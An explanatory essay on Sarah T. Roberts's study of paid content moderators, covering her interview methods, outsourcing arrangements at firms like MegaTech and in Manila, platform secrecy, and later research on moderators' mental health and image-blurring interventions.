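# Sarah T. Roberts's research on commercial content moderation and Behind the Screen

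## Who Roberts studied and how

Commercial content moderation is the paid, organised screening of what people post on websites and social media. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studies the people who do it. By UCLA's account, she coined the term in 2010 while she was a doctoral student. *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), her dissertation at the University of Illinois, draws on interviews with seven people, most of them in North America. The book that grew out of it, also titled *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2019), adds a chapter on moderators in Manila.

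### Paid and volunteer moderators

Moderators decide whether user-generated content, meaning the comments, pictures and videos that a site's users upload, stays up. Some sites screen items before they appear. More often, a user flags an item that is already online, according to *Digital Refuse* (Roberts, 2016), an article that compares moderation with the export of rubbish. Companies also complain that someone has posted material they own. The moderator judges each item by the site's rules, the relevant law and the taste of the site's presumed audience, which may live in another country and speak the moderator's second language.

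Software already did part of this work in 2014. Roberts lists searches for banned words, filters that estimate how much bare skin a picture shows, and tools that match copyrighted material. People judged most of the rest. Moderation protects the site's brand, helps it comply with the law and keeps its audience willing to come back. In *Abuse*, Roberts (2021) calls moderation a "bidirectional gatekeeping mechanism" because moderators decide what stays up as well as what is removed.

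Early online communities also had moderators, but most were unpaid. On bulletin board systems (text-only forums that users dialled into by modem) and Usenet (a worldwide network of discussion groups), volunteers kept order in groups they belonged to. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019), a review of the book, stresses that participants knew who the moderators were and accepted that a forum needed them. Commercial moderators, by contrast, are anonymous to users and apply a company's rules.

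Businesses have used volunteer moderators too. AOL, an early internet provider, once relied on them, and some later sued for pay, as the journalist Adrian Chen and Roberts recalled in a 2014 conversation (Chen, in *The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters*). Reddit and Wikipedia still use volunteers, as Roberts pointed out in 2018 in *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*. So moderation is "commercial" in her sense when someone pays for it and organises it on a large scale, regardless of who owns the site.

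Roberts knew the volunteer arrangement firsthand. In 1994 she was an undergraduate in Madison, Wisconsin, where she used her dormitory phone line to reach bulletin boards and worked in the campus computer lab. There she first saw Mosaic, the browser that brought pictures to the web for a mass public, and said it would never take off because everyone knew the internet was made of text. She later worked in information technology for about fifteen years before returning to university. Roberts admitted to Chen that she feels some nostalgia for the early internet, but she called it "a little anachronistic" to look back on it as a golden age, because one wrong click on Usenet could show a person something they would never forget.

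### A newspaper story about Iowa

In the summer of 2010 Roberts read a short *New York Times* story about Caleris, an outsourcing call centre in rural Iowa that had begun to offer content screening. Its hourly staff reviewed uploads for major internet sites, and the material included obscenity, hate speech, war footage and the abuse of children and animals. The reporter described burnout and psychological trouble among screeners there and elsewhere. At another firm, Telecommunications On Demand, people earning $8 to $12 an hour flicked through pages of 300 images. Some firms had started to provide counselling.

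Roberts sent the story to friends, fellow students and professors, nearly all long-time internet users and several of them scholars of digital media, and asked whether they had heard of this job. None had, except a few who had seen the same article. In a talk nine years later, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Behind the Screen*, she recalled that people usually then asked whether computers did that work. She concluded that the companies meant to keep the practice hidden. Her colleagues' ignorance is weak evidence for that on its own, since people are unaware of many jobs that nobody is hiding. The non-disclosure agreements she came across later, which forbade moderators to discuss their work, are much stronger evidence.

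### Finding the moderators

From mid-2010, Roberts searched Google every quarter for phrases such as "video content moderation" and "content moderation services". She noted which firms advertised, where they were and which ones disappeared. These notes gave her a rough picture of the industry and a list of places where she might find workers.

Roberts first tried to recruit interviewees in Iowa. She posted flyers and talked to public librarians in the towns around Caleris, but no one volunteered, and travelling there without any interviews arranged would have cost too much. She suspected that the press coverage had led call centres in the region to warn their staff against talking, but she could not confirm it.

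After that she looked for interviewees through people she knew and by cold-emailing firms on her list. Between June 2012 and January 2013 she interviewed seven people at three companies, all of which appear under invented names.

| Company | Who spoke | How Roberts reached them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diginews Corp., a news site on the US East Coast | A former comment moderator; a former executive | Her own personal and professional contacts | In person |
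| MegaTech, a large Silicon Valley social media firm | Three current and former contractors | Someone realised that an acquaintance did this work; referrals followed | By Skype |
| OnlineExperts, a Canadian firm that manages social media for clients | The chief operations officer, himself a former moderator; a moderator in Scotland | A cold email to the firm, then a list of contacts from the officer | By Skype |

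The news executive and the chief operations officer spoke as managers. The other five people described the job mainly from a worker's point of view, and three of them worked at MegaTech.

Roberts based each interview loosely on the same thirteen questions. She asked how people had found the job, what training they got, what a typical day looked like, what steps they took to screen an item, what made them proud and how the work made them feel. She deliberately did not ask about the worst thing they had seen, because she thought journalists were already covering that and the question could do further harm. The subject still came up in some conversations, and a few people said it was a relief to talk to someone outside the company.

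Several of the moderators broke their non-disclosure agreements by speaking to Roberts and could have lost their jobs. She therefore removed the names of people and workplaces, keeping only details that readers need to understand the setting, such as MegaTech's location in Silicon Valley.

Roberts analyzed the conversations using grounded theory, in which the researcher builds categories from the material rather than testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. She recorded and transcribed the conversations, wrote long memos to herself after each one, tagged passages by theme, and kept comparing the passages and revising the themes.

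She also studied the moderation firms' own advertising, asking what the words and pictures together implied to a likely customer. The Caleris website paired a quiet farm scene with the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India." Roberts took this to mean that the firm was selling its workers' identity (white, Midwestern, native speakers of American English) along with the screening. Firms in the Philippines promoted their staff's knowledge of American English and popular culture, and offered clients "virtual captives", the trade's term for an outside team that works as if it were the client's own. Outsiders can check this part of her evidence most easily because the firms published it. It is good evidence of what the firms thought customers wanted to buy, but weak evidence of what happened during shifts.

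### The Manila interviews

Roberts acknowledged in her dissertation that she could reach only Western, English-speaking workers employed in-house or at specialist firms. Her study included no one from call centres abroad or from microlabor sites, which are online marketplaces that pay for each small task. She hoped to go to the Philippines next.

Akgul (2019), in *Book Review*, reports that the book's Manila chapter is based on Roberts's interviews with five moderators in Eastwood City, a business district full of outsourcing firms. According to Jacobin, the group met in a café by the Eastwood Mall. The interviews must have taken place between October 2014 and June 2018. In October 2014, Roberts was still telling Chen about interviews in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in North America, and asking him how the Manila workers he had met compared. By June 2018, she was writing about Manila bars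 where happy hour starts at seven in the morning, when the night shift ends. Including the original seven interviewees, Roberts interviewed at least twelve people.

### Universities, funders and Twitter

Roberts did the core interviews as a student at Illinois, funded by a dissertation fellowship and the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a US federal agency. She joined the University of Western Ontario in 2013, before finishing her dissertation, and moved to UCLA in 2016. There, after the main fieldwork, she co-founded the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2) with Safiya Noble, a friend from the Illinois doctoral programme. The centre's known funding consists of a $2.9 million Minderoo Foundation award to launch an initiative on technology and power, which UCLA announced in August 2020, and an Archewell Foundation gift, which it announced in January 2021. Her UCLA faculty profile,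 *Sarah T. Roberts*, lists her as the centre's faculty director, a Twitter staff researcher in 2022 and an expert witness in several court cases. The foundation money and the Twitter job came too late to influence the interviews she had already published, but readers of her later statements about platforms may want to know about both.

### How much the interviews can support

The twelve people Roberts studied are a tiny sample of a workforce that she put at around 100,000 in her Council on Foreign Relations talk. The number matters less than how she found them, which affected who was in a position to agree to take part. The moderator in Scotland came from a list that the moderator's boss's office would have had good reason to fill with contented staff.

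The chief operations officer drew up that list, and Roberts picked from it. The three MegaTech contractors reached Roberts through a chain of referrals, so they may have shared grievances as well as an employer. The comment moderator is very likely the woman the book calls Melinda Graham, whose job Akgul dates to 2007 and 2008, so she was probably describing events several years old.

Roberts told her audience at the Council that about six firms had each assured her that they were MegaTech, and that she would neither confirm nor deny it. The firms' responses may suggest that she described something common in Silicon Valley. But because she does not identify the company, no company can dispute a particular claim, and no other researcher can test one against the company's records.

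Some interviewees said that the job did them no real harm, then almost immediately described how it was affecting them. Roberts gave weight to the second statement and used her memos to keep track of such moments. Her interpretation may well be right, but in those cases the finding depends on her judgement as well as on the workers' testimony.

Roberts defends her small sample by arguing that a random one was never available, because people have to agree to an in-depth interview, and that depth can reveal pressures shared by people in quite different jobs. The industry's secrecy makes this defence more convincing than it would be for, say, a study of teachers. In 2013 a reporter from NPR, the US public radio network, asked major technology firms to let her speak to their in-house moderators, and all of them refused. To Roberts's knowledge, no academic study had collected any evidence from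 such workers before hers. Seven interviews are enough to establish that a job exists, how it works and what it can do to a person, but not how often it has those effects, which Roberts did not design them to measure.

A sample like this gives the weakest support when Roberts generalises to places she had not yet visited. In 2014 she told Chen that moderation was almost never a full-time job with full benefits. Chen, just back from reporting in Manila, replied that at the big outsourcing firms there it was a full-time job with full benefits. Two years later Roberts wrote that an outsourcing job in the Philippines could be a good professional job with relatively high pay.

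Reviewers have not questioned her about any of this. Gerrard (2020), in a book review for *New Media & Society*, calls the research ground-breaking and the decision not to ask about the worst content "admirably ethical". Akgul finds the study thorough. Both list rural Iowa and India among the places where Roberts did her interviews, but her recruitment in Iowa had failed, and neither reviewer describes an interviewee from either place. Gerrard also writes that what unites all the workers is "the prevalence of mental health issues". Measuring how common these issues are among moderators would require a survey or a clinical study, and Roberts herself noted in 2016 that no psychological or long-term study of moderators yet existed.

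## How platforms organise and outsource moderation

Moderators may work on a Silicon Valley campus, in a call centre in Manila or at home, and one platform may use moderators in all three settings. In her dissertation, Roberts sorted these jobs into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Place of work | Employer | Pay | Contact with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The platform's own offices | The platform, or a contracting firm that supplies staff to it | Usually the best of the four | A team on the same site |
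| Boutique firm | The firm's office, or home | A specialist in moderation or in managing brands online | Regular wages or payment per job | Varies; at a home-based firm, mostly by chat |
| Call centre | A large site, often open day and night | An outsourcing firm with many clients | Varies by country; low and hourly in the US | Many colleagues, but often an ocean away from the platform |
| Microlabor site | Anywhere with an internet connection | None; people take tasks one at a time | Per item, often pennies | Almost none |

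"In-house" moderators work on the platform's premises, but the platform does not necessarily employ them. The three MegaTech interviewees all worked on the company's campus, but outside firms had hired them as contractors.

Microlabor sites pay the least. In October 2011, a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk offered one cent for judging one potentially offensive image. To earn $8 an hour, the bottom of the pay range at Telecommunications On Demand, a worker would have had to judge 800 images an hour, or one every 4.5 seconds, without pausing to look for the next task. Roberts cites research that found many people on the site working for $2 an hour or less, and at one cent an image, even $2 an hour requires a decision every 18 seconds.

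Companies mix these arrangements. A platform might keep a team of contractors at headquarters and send some of the work to call centres in Manila or Gurgaon, or the overflow to a microlabor site. Facebook was using the microlabor site oDesk by 2012, when several people who screened its content there gave internal documents to Adrian Chen, then a reporter at Gawker. The mixture also makes it harder for moderators to identify one another. Roberts told the Council on Foreign Relations that people in different industries, with different job titles, may not recognise that they do the same work.

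### A flagged video at MegaTech

Of Roberts's three MegaTech interviewees, Max Breen had left the job about a year before his interview, Josh Santos was in his last week, and Caitlyn Brooks had worked there for three months.

In Breen's time, the process began when a viewer pressed the flag button beneath a video. Software then checked the video for copyrighted material and pornography, and cleared or removed what it could. Everything else went into a queue, from which moderators took ten videos at a time. The screen showed about 30 stills from each video (40 by the time Santos worked there), so moderators often did not need to play it. They entered each decision with a hot key and received a new batch after the tenth video.

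Videos that puzzled a moderator went from the main queue to a second tier, and other queues held videos in particular languages. A hot key sent suspected child abuse material and its attached data directly to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Moderators escalated suicide threats to Security and Policy (SecPol), the full-time employees who wrote the company's internal rules. Brooks said the team tried to look at every video within an hour of it being flagged.

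Breen reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, and Santos called the job "factory work, almost". Over an eight-hour day, including breaks, Breen averaged 14 to 19 seconds per video. By the end of his contract he needed only one to three seconds for a routine video, so 2,000 of those would have taken less than two hours. Videos of people speaking took far longer. A man talking to a webcam for fifteen minutes might be a conspiracy theorist or might be inciting hatred, and a moderator could not tell which from the stills.

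The pace has not eased much since. Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They often start with the items that take the least time, so some harmful posts stay up and some harmless ones come down. The number of decisions is therefore a poor measure of how well someone moderates.

About four months into Santos's contract, MegaTech moved spam and pornography, which anyone could recognise in half a second, to a team in India. Santos estimated that these videos made up 60 to 70% of the volume. The Californian moderators kept the hate speech, harassment and violence, and their daily totals fell by more than half. Managers had rated them on how many videos they reviewed, so the change "ruined our metrics", as Santos put it, and the managers had to find another way to judge their competence.

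MegaTech had tried India once before. Breen said the earlier attempt was "such a disaster" that the company cancelled it, because the contractors took down pictures of families at the beach in bikinis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* treats complaints like his as a sign of wider scepticism about Indian moderators. Such complaints are weak evidence about the moderators' abilities, because Breen was describing events from before he arrived, and Santos, who also criticised the new team's decisions, was talking about people who had taken over most of his own team's videos. Santos also said MegaTech had trained them less thoroughly than it had trained the Californians. Poor training would produce many of the mistakes that both men blamed on culture.

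### One year, three months off, one more year

MegaTech took on its contract moderators for a year. They then had to leave for at least three months before they could return for one final year. They earned an hourly wage, which Santos said was three times what he had made in a restaurant. The job came without health insurance, though Brooks mentioned a medical plan that people could sign up for. Contractors wore red badges and employees wore white ones. The contractors walked past a climbing wall in the lobby every day but could not use it because the company's insurance did not cover them.

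Many contractors hoped for a white badge, but few got one. Breen knew of two people who had moved from a contract to a permanent job. One spoke Arabic, which the company badly needed, and Breen understood that it had promised him the permanent job when it hired him.

According to Santos, MegaTech, one of the richest companies on the internet, said it staffed an essential function this way because the work is psychologically unsafe for longer than a year. Breen gave the same reason as the charitable explanation, then added that people kept on the same wage for several years would strike or quit. Santos suspected that speed was also a factor. He thought he had peaked after four or five months. After that, he grew slower and more cautious because each new borderline case unsettled something he had learned.

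Roberts puts more weight on the company's interests. Constant turnover makes it hard for moderators to organise, and a contract workforce is easy to enlarge or shrink. If harm shows up months or years later, the company can say that the moderator was never its employee.

The health explanation is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets people return for a second year after a three-month break. But the dissertation quotes no MegaTech managers, and the other motives are inferences from the contracts' effects. A company could adopt such contracts simply because Silicon Valley already used them for technical support and software testing, as Roberts notes, and find the other advantages convenient.

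### Working from home for OnlineExperts

OnlineExperts, the Canadian boutique firm, had about 260 staff and no office. Its moderators worked from home in roughly 20 languages for about $10 an hour. Thirteen managers each ran a chat room where their team warned one another about trouble on clients' sites and kept one another company.

A MegaTech moderator learned one set of rules until they became automatic, while a moderator at OnlineExperts might work for several newspapers or brands in one shift, each with its own rules, some very strict and others tolerant of almost anything. The work at OnlineExperts depended more on knowledge of the world than on speed. The firm first put students on its news sites, but found that they lacked the historical background to follow the arguments and replaced them with people over 40. When Facebook pages became a larger part of the business, it went back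 to hiring younger people.

Clients paid OnlineExperts to answer customers in a brand's name and write posts to start conversations, as well as to remove comments. One snack company called in the firm when a picture supporting gay rights on its Facebook page drew more than 20,000 comments in four hours, many of them homophobic. Roberts writes that the staff sometimes posed as ordinary consumers. In the remarks she quotes, Rick Roth, a manager who had started at the firm as a moderator, describes only posting for the brand, but her interviewee from the news site talked about inventing false identities to recommend its articles.

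Roth told clients that his moderators were worth more than cheaper ones abroad because they wrote like native speakers. He said that when people work in a second language, sometimes "the words get mixed up". That may be true, but it was also his firm's sales pitch.

### Manila

Outsourcing firms in the Philippines answer that pitch by promoting their staff's command of American English. Roberts pointed out at the Council that they present this as a coincidence, even though the United States once ruled the country. Carrigan (2016), in *Moderating social media and the challenge of normativity*, quotes reporting that moderation companies say the country's ties to the United States also help Filipinos judge what Americans will find offensive.

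History only partly explains why moderation work went to the Philippines. In her article on digital refuse, Roberts also lists cheap labour, favourable tax terms and the infrastructure to handle uploads at any hour. According to Akgul's account of the book, the business zones around Manila offer foreign clients uninterrupted power and plenty of bandwidth. Trade unions there are weak. By 2011 the Philippines had more call-centre workers than India, with a tenth of the population, so the industry already had buildings, night shifts and staff when moderation work arrived.

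The five people Roberts met in Eastwood City said their job was speeding up. One of them, Drake Pineda, had to clear 150 tickets an hour, and a colleague remembered when the quota was 100. The time for each ticket had dropped from 36 seconds to 24. They blamed the increase partly on cheaper competition from India. Their group had meanwhile shrunk from 105 people to 24.

At 150 tickets an hour, a Manila moderator would handle 1,200 in an eight-hour shift, fewer than the number of videos Breen reviewed in California. The comparison is rough because some of the Manila tickets were dating app profiles, which take a different amount of time to review than videos. It suggests the Manila workers were disadvantaged less by their hourly pace than by having little protection from cheaper competitors. When MegaTech sent work to India, the Californians lost the easy videos and their performance measure,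 whereas the Manila workers risked losing their whole contract.

The Californians were recent graduates who thought a famous name on their CVs might help their careers. In the Philippines, Jacobin notes, people took moderation jobs when they could not get the more sought-after call-centre posts. Neither group had much say over the rules. Santos felt that MegaTech presented American values as a global viewpoint. For example, the company removed topless pictures that many Europeans would not have objected to. Moderators in Manila had to apply standards like that to posts from countries other than their own or the platform's.

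Pay is harder to compare. Carrigan quotes reporting that Filipino moderators cost a fraction of American wages, but it gives no exact figure. Later figures from Colombia give some idea of the gap. TikTok moderators there were earning about $10 a day, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok’s boom* (2022), roughly what Roth's moderators made in an hour. In May 2019 Facebook announced a minimum of $15 an hour for outsourced moderators in the United States, or $120 for an eight-hour day. At the Council that autumn, Roberts observed that the promise applied only in the United States, though much of the work was done elsewhere.

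### Brand protection

Roberts argues that platforms pay for moderation primarily to manage their brands. She told the Council that a television studio would not open its doors and broadcast whatever passers-by chose to do, and that a platform that sells advertising has the same need for control. Roth agreed entirely. He described his business as brand protection and believed there was no free speech on commercial sites to defend.

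People in wars and uprisings also used MegaTech to reach an audience. During the Arab Spring, when protests and armed revolts spread across several Arab countries, the company left up footage that its rules on violence would normally have excluded. It did the same with the war in Syria, adding age limits to the most graphic videos. Santos remembered footage of a school bombing that had killed some twenty children. But the team had to remove videos of murders and interrogations from Mexico's drug war. When Santos and a colleague objected, SecPol told them that the Mexican material was not newsworthy enough.

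Roberts sees an American outlook in choices like these, and argues that a platform can end up supporting US foreign policy through what it displays and what it takes down. Brooks independently described the same difference in treatment, so the double standard is well supported, but its cause is much less clear. Santos attributed it to one member of SecPol who cared deeply about the Middle East. Another possible defence is that the videos served different purposes, though nobody at MegaTech seems to have offered it to Santos. People on both sides of the drug war were uploading the footage, and a gang that films a murder to frighten its enemies has a different purpose from a witness who films a bombing to summon help. MegaTech already drew that kind of line elsewhere, allowing documentary film of the Columbine school shooting and removing videos that glorified the killers.

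These explanations have little to do with the brand, but another of Santos's examples fits Roberts's theory better. He said that MegaTech left al-Qaeda's videos up until a newspaper reported that it was hosting them, and that SecPol wrote a rule on foreign terrorist organisations only after that report. In his experience, the rules changed when something became a legal problem or an embarrassment. Together, the two cases suggest that MegaTech had to act when its brand was at risk, and that its staff were otherwise largely free to follow their own convictions.

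In *Digital detritus*, Roberts (2018) takes the commercial argument further. Her example is "The Terror of War", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, which Facebook removed in 2016 and restored after protests. She argues that platforms ultimately judge a post by its potential to bring in revenue, and that an "operating logic of opacity" keeps users from seeing this. Her claim is hard to accept without qualification, because MegaTech kept up war footage of dead children, which is unlikely to attract advertisers. One could reply that the footage drew viewers and made the site seem indispensable, but a theory that can explain both removal and display this way is difficult to test.

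### Reasons for secrecy, and what platforms now disclose

Platforms say they keep their moderation rules private because users who knew the exact limits could post material just within them, and because competitors could copy methods that had cost money to develop. Breen, who had little cause to defend MegaTech, supported the first reason, saying that publishing the internal rules would make them very easy to skirt. He also admitted that the vague public version "gives us wiggle room".

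Roberts thinks platforms also keep their detailed rules private because the rules would show what people try to upload and spoil the image of a site devoted to fun and self-expression. Contracts with outside firms help protect that image. In her article on digital refuse, Roberts compares these contracts to the layers of suppliers between a clothing brand and a factory, because a distressed moderator in Manila has no practical way to complain to Facebook or Google, and the platform can plausibly deny responsibility.

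The platforms' two reasons might justify hiding the rules, but they do not explain why moderators are forbidden to discuss wages, quotas or contract length. Knowing that MegaTech's moderators get no health insurance would not help anyone get a forbidden video past them. Roberts's explanation is therefore stronger for the secrecy about working conditions. On 24 April 2018, Facebook weakened the case for hiding the rules by publishing a detailed version of its guidelines, which it had closely guarded until then. It also introduced a right to appeal. Roberts welcomed this as a possible new era, but noted that the company had revealed much less about the moderators.

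Staff numbers came out piecemeal. Facebook disclosed in its "Hard Questions" blog posts that it relied on about 15,000 moderators at 20 sites (Discard Studies, *No insides on the outsides*, 2019). Most of them worked for other firms, such as Cognizant and CPL. Totals for the whole industry remained guesses. A former MySpace security chief, in reporting quoted by Carrigan, put the figure at well over 100,000. Roberts estimated about 100,000 in 2019, working from what Google and Facebook had published, and thought this might be too low. *Business bookshelf* (2019), the Star Tribune's review of her book, gave an estimate of 150,000.

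The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish regularly how many people they assign to moderating their EU services, broken down by official EU language, and to describe those people's training and support. Outsiders can therefore see, for instance, whether a platform has any moderators who can read Latvian. The Act does not require platforms to disclose what moderators earn, how long their contracts last or which outsourcing firm employs them.

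## Psychological harm and the attempts to remedy it

Max Breen told Roberts that he handled stress well and that moderating for MegaTech "never got to me too bad". He also said that he had gained weight, was probably drinking more at the time, and had tried to leave his girlfriend before realising that he was taking the job out on her. All three MegaTech moderators contradicted themselves in this way, and Roberts suspected that the job encouraged it. A good moderator can cope with the content, so admitting distress would mean admitting that they were bad at the job.

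### What the moderators described

A year after leaving MegaTech, Breen no longer thought about the videos every month, but something still occasionally reminded him of one. He thought this might stop after a decade. While he worked there, his girlfriend once made a joke about a horse during an intimate moment. He had seen a bestiality video earlier that day, and he shut down for the night. In a 2017 interview with UCLA, Roberts told what may be the same story, about a man who pushed his partner away when an image flashed into his mind and could not bring himself to explain why. Psychologists call such unwanted memories intrusions.

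Melinda Green, the former comment moderator, worked mostly with text. She cried a lot, felt dirty, and slipped out of classes to check the comments. Many of the slurs she deleted were aimed at gay people like her, and she began to assume that strangers secretly wished her harm. She thought the job had contributed to her depression and isolation. Rick Roth, the manager at OnlineExperts, could forget the day's comments by jumping into his pool, but some of his moderators told him they could not sleep, and some quit.

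Others said they were much less affected. Caitlyn Brooks, three months into the job, said that violent images were "fleeting" and that she was mostly fine, although she sometimes had to stop and talk to a colleague. Josh Santos called his time at MegaTech "one of the least stressful years of my life" and said he would probably have taken the job permanently. He said that violence and pornography did not bother him much, but hate speech and conspiracy theories did.

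Roberts thought that Santos and Brooks might be playing down the effects to cope. That is possible, but if a moderator's denial also counts as a sign of harm, no answer could show that someone was unharmed. Santos plausibly attributed his calm to having become comfortable with the job. He had also found his previous job, waiting tables, much harder.

### Why the work wears people down

Breen said that the content stayed mostly the same during his contract but that "it's the accumulation". It began to weigh on him after a couple of months, and the gore from the Arab Spring affected him especially badly. In Roberts's account, then, harm can build up without a single unbearable video. She also describes several features of the job that made it harder to recover in ordinary ways.

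Some moderators kept quiet about their work. Breen's girlfriend urged him to talk, but he did not want to burden her, and he thought his whole team felt the same. Santos gave acquaintances what he called a cute summary of the job and left out the details. The non-disclosure agreements gave moderators another reason not to talk. The MegaTech moderators seldom discussed the videos at length, even among themselves.

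In Breen's time, the team kept each other company. They went to pub quizzes and stayed after work to play board games, and he said he could not have done the job without them. But by the end of Santos's contract, people were going to lunch in pairs. Santos blamed competition for the few permanent jobs, which led some contractors to disregard their colleagues to advance their own careers. Constant turnover made things worse, because the team never recovered after certain people left.

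The short contracts also meant that MegaTech might never learn of harm that appeared later. Roberts told UCLA that moderators get no mandatory therapy when they leave, and asked how anyone could track their long-term health. Her own study could not, because she interviewed people at one point in their lives. She called for research that would follow moderators for years.

### Counselling at MegaTech

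When MegaTech took Breen on, he understood that his contract would include some access to counselling, but nobody told him how to get it. A counsellor finally came to lead a group session two weeks before he left. By Santos's time, a psychologist visited regularly and offered group and individual sessions, but Roberts reports that few people used them.

Brooks arrived at a meeting about stress in a good mood and left feeling worse. She did not trust the two psychologists and disliked being pushed to talk about feelings that the team had never put into words. Most of the others spent the session complaining about the job.

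In his exit interview, Breen told his manager that companies should force moderators to attend counselling. He reasoned that people who wanted to protect their friends from the content would want to protect a therapist from it too, so a voluntary service would miss many of those who needed it. But Brooks's experience suggests that mandatory attendance does not make moderators trust the person running the session, and that a group may be the wrong place to start.

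Breen also suggested that MegaTech tell moderators when their reports of child abuse or suicide threats had helped someone, which would have cost the company very little. Moderators usually heard nothing more after making these reports. An INTERPOL officer had once told the team how investigators found an abused boy within a day or two from a regional shop's logo on a bag under his bed. Knowing that this could happen made the work easier for Breen to bear.

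### Surveys and clinical interviews

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how common such problems are, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found little agreement about what to measure. Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University started with a qualitative study, *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), in which moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material described anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. The team then ran an anonymous online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Anyone could answer it, so traumatised moderators may have been more likely to take part.

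*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced that problem by surveying one company, where about 80% of the moderators replied. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) added diagnostic interviews and a comparison group. For *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the outsourcing firm TaskUs followed the firm's own moderators through a resilience programme.

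| Study | Moderators | Instrument | Main result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 167, online | CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week | 34.6% had moderate to severe distress | None |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 at one company | CORE-10 | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress | None |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | Questionnaires on PTSD and depression | 25.9% passed the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% for depression | None |
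| Gauthier and colleagues, US | 19 in the Seattle area | The same questionnaires, plus clinical interviews | 26.3% passed the PTSD cut-off; interviewers diagnosed 5.3% | 26 data labelers and technical support workers |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 at TaskUs | Questionnaires on burnout, stress and resilience | No significant rise in secondary traumatic stress | None |

In post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), symptoms such as intrusive memories persist after a trauma. The American diagnostic manual accepts images on a screen as a possible cause only if viewing them is part of a person's work. Moderators can therefore qualify for the diagnosis without having been in danger themselves.

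Of the 19 Seattle moderators in the table, five scored above the PTSD questionnaire's cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one of the 19 with current PTSD. A high questionnaire score is a reason to examine someone, and surveys that count such scores as cases are likely to overstate how many people have the disorder.

The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, with averages of about 5 points and 0.04 on a scale that runs to 80. But even the moderators' average was low, and part of the gap comes from the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which all 19 moderators had but only one of the 26 comparison workers had. That worker scored one point, which averages to 0.04 across the group.

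The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers. Eleven moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the other workers. But Gauthier and colleagues did not assess the moderators before they started the job, so some of that depression may have begun earlier. Three months later, the difference in current mood disorders had disappeared. The groups were also so small that one or two people can change the result.

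Hazardous drinking, by contrast, was more common in the comparison group, where ten of the 26 workers reported it, than among the moderators, where two of the 19 did. This does not contradict Breen, who was describing a change in his own habits, but it is a reason not to treat heavy drinking as typical of the job. The comparison group is less than ideal, because customer support can be stressful too.

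The evidence supports several of Roberts's explanations better than the idea that harm simply rises with hours of exposure. Among the international moderators, those who had discussed their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression. This fits what Roberts heard about silence, although depressed people may also withdraw and talk less. A worse workplace culture was associated with more severe depression in both samples. Hours spent on distressing content predicted neither condition, but most people in the study spent about four hours a day or less on it, too narrow a range to show much. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content daily did report more distress than those who saw it less often.

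The same survey gives some support to Santos. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved, so moderation can be a relief for someone leaving another stressful job.

Spence and DeMarco also found that moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (distress from exposure to other people's suffering) but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. This fits Brooks's distrust of the psychologists at MegaTech, and it complicates Breen's case for compulsory sessions, since the employer would be making people attend.

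TaskUs holds its sessions during paid working time, and 80 to 90% of moderators attend, which may achieve much of what Breen wanted. It is less clear whether the sessions work. Secondary traumatic stress stayed level while burnout rose slightly, but Savio and colleagues had no control group, arguing that it would be unethical to withhold support from some moderators. Only 131 of the original 311 people supplied data at the last stage, 11 to 16 months into the job, and the researchers could not tell how many of the others had left the company. Roberts had worried about struggling moderators who quit. If those struggling most had left, the average would look steady even though the work was harming people.

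### Blurring, greyscale and silent pictures

Santos told Roberts that screams and crying affected him more than blood, so reviewing silent thumbnails was much easier than playing a video. Companies have since tried to make images less upsetting by blurring them or removing the colour.

The evidence that altering images helps moderators is weak. In a 2019 trial, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan had real moderators review ordinary images for two weeks, then altered ones for two weeks. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blurring lowered it among 37, who found it frustrating to work with. Neither reduced negative mood. In a 2020 experiment with mock moderators, Das and colleagues found that people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended in a better mood than people who saw unblurred images. A fixed blur gave no such advantage, so control over the blur may have mattered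 more than the blur itself.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka and Takarangi, 2026) describes both trials and reports two new, larger experiments. In the first, the researchers assigned 309 mock moderators to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in greyscale, blurred or unaltered. Neither change reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusions. In the second, they let another 365 people choose the format. Participants chose blurring only 14% of the time and greyscale 16%, and those who chose either were no better off. The researchers suspect that people imagine whatever the filter hides.

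Advice to think differently about the images has been no more effective. Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, tested this on 202 mock moderators and found no benefit. They also describe an experiment in which looking at pictures of things like baby animals during breaks made experienced moderators more stressed.

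A single session with 32 images cannot show whether greyscale helps after months of work. The trials also did not test Santos's remark, because they used silent still pictures. A proper test would have moderators judge the same videos with and without sound. Santos's thumbnails removed movement as well as sound, and he saw each scene only briefly.

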